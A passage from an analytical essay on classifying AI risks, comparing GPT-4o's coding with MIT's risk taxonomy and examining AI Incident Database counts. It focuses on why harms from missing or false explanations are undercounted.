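In *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues had GPT-4o assign the risks in MIT's repository to MIT's seven domains. It chose the same domain as the human coder for 83% of them. Many of the disagreements involved misuse, misinformation or system failures, and the team argues that these were not necessarily mistakes because a risk can belong to several domains. For example, one risk was the use of an ideal system for a purpose its creators didn't intend. MIT had put it under system safety, but GPT-4o put it under misuse.

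Agreement of 83% means that about one risk in six would move to another domain. Agreement could be lower for harms from explanations, because their plausible codes, such as 1.1, 2.2, 5.1 and 7.4, are spread over four domains. Comparing domains also can't detect confusion between 7.3 and 7.4, which both belong to domain 7. That confusion is likely whenever a faulty explanation leads someone to approve a faulty model.

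A better study would have two people code the same records independently and report their agreement for each subdomain. It should include hard cases such as the bank's false explanation, because easy records can produce a high agreement rate even if the coders disagree on every borderline case.

### What incident counts show

Unlike taxonomies, which describe what could happen, incident databases record what people have noticed. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives incident counts by MIT category. Volunteers edit the database, which relies mainly on news reports. Mylius built the language model tool for classifying the incidents and, in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), calls it a proof of concept.

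The counts for entity, intent and timing each total 988 incidents. The page shows counts for only the five largest domains, so the figures for the other two and for 7.4 are calculated from the rest.

| Category | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of risks in MIT's preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% | 16% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% | 26% |
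| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% | 15% |
| 3. Misinformation | 109 | 11% | 4% |
| 2. Privacy and security | 76 | 8% | 12% |
| 5 and 6 together | About 40 | 4% | 26% |
| 7.4 alone | At most 8 | Below 1% | 3% |

Subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, accounts for 253 of the 261 incidents in domain 7. If each incident has only one subdomain, the domain's other subdomains, including 7.4, have at most 8 incidents between them. Rao and colleagues classified an earlier set of 869 incidents with a different tool and also found that fewer than 1% belonged in 7.4, so the low count doesn't seem to be specific to one tool.

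Developers rarely mention the problem either. Rao and colleagues examined the model cards (short descriptions) of about 460,000 AI models on the website Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and in most of those the developer had left the template unfilled. Lack of transparency made up less than 1% of the risks developers described. Yet it is one of the better-covered subjects in AGORA, a collection of laws and policies on AI, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, so lawmakers evidently worry about it more than incident reports would suggest.

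The accuracy of the automatic codes is uncertain. A pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares a language model's ratings with a consensus of human experts, but it covers only ten incidents, one from each domain and a second from each of the three most common domains. A single disagreement would change the agreement rate by ten percentage points. Even if two of the ten incidents were drawn at random from domain 7, the chance that either came from subdomain 7.4 would be at most about 6%, so the study provides almost no evidence about this subdomain.

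The counts would be a poor measure of harm even if every incident were coded perfectly. According to TIME, journalists cover only some incidents, and not all of those reach the database. Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report only the most serious incidents. One incident can also have many victims. The database would probably record the bank's formula once, however many people it had refused.

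Harms from missing or false explanations can go unrecorded under 7.4 for further reasons. An applicant who doesn't know about the −10 can't report it, and if she believes a false explanation, she has no reason to complain. If a journalist uncovers the formula, the story will be about discrimination, and a coder will reasonably choose 1.1. If faulty heat maps lead a hospital to use a bad model, the missed tumours will be recorded under 7.3.

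Timing has a similar effect. About 2% of the incidents occurred before deployment, compared with 13% of the risks in the repository. An auditor who misreads a heat map does so before deployment, when no one has been harmed and the press has nothing to report. If patients are harmed later, the press coverage may not mention the audit.

None of this establishes that hidden harms are common, since eight or fewer incidents would be consistent with either thousands of undiscovered cases or very few. A regulator could get a better estimate by sampling decisions instead of waiting for reports. Suppose she draws 300 of the bank's refusals at random, resubmits each with only group membership changed, and finds that 12 become acceptances. She also reads the bank's letters to those 12 people and finds that 9 don't mention the group. Discrimination then affected 4% of the sampled refusals, and 3% also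 involved an explanation that left out the deciding factor. If the two problems were recorded separately, the 12 cases would count under 1.1 and the 9 letters under 7.4.
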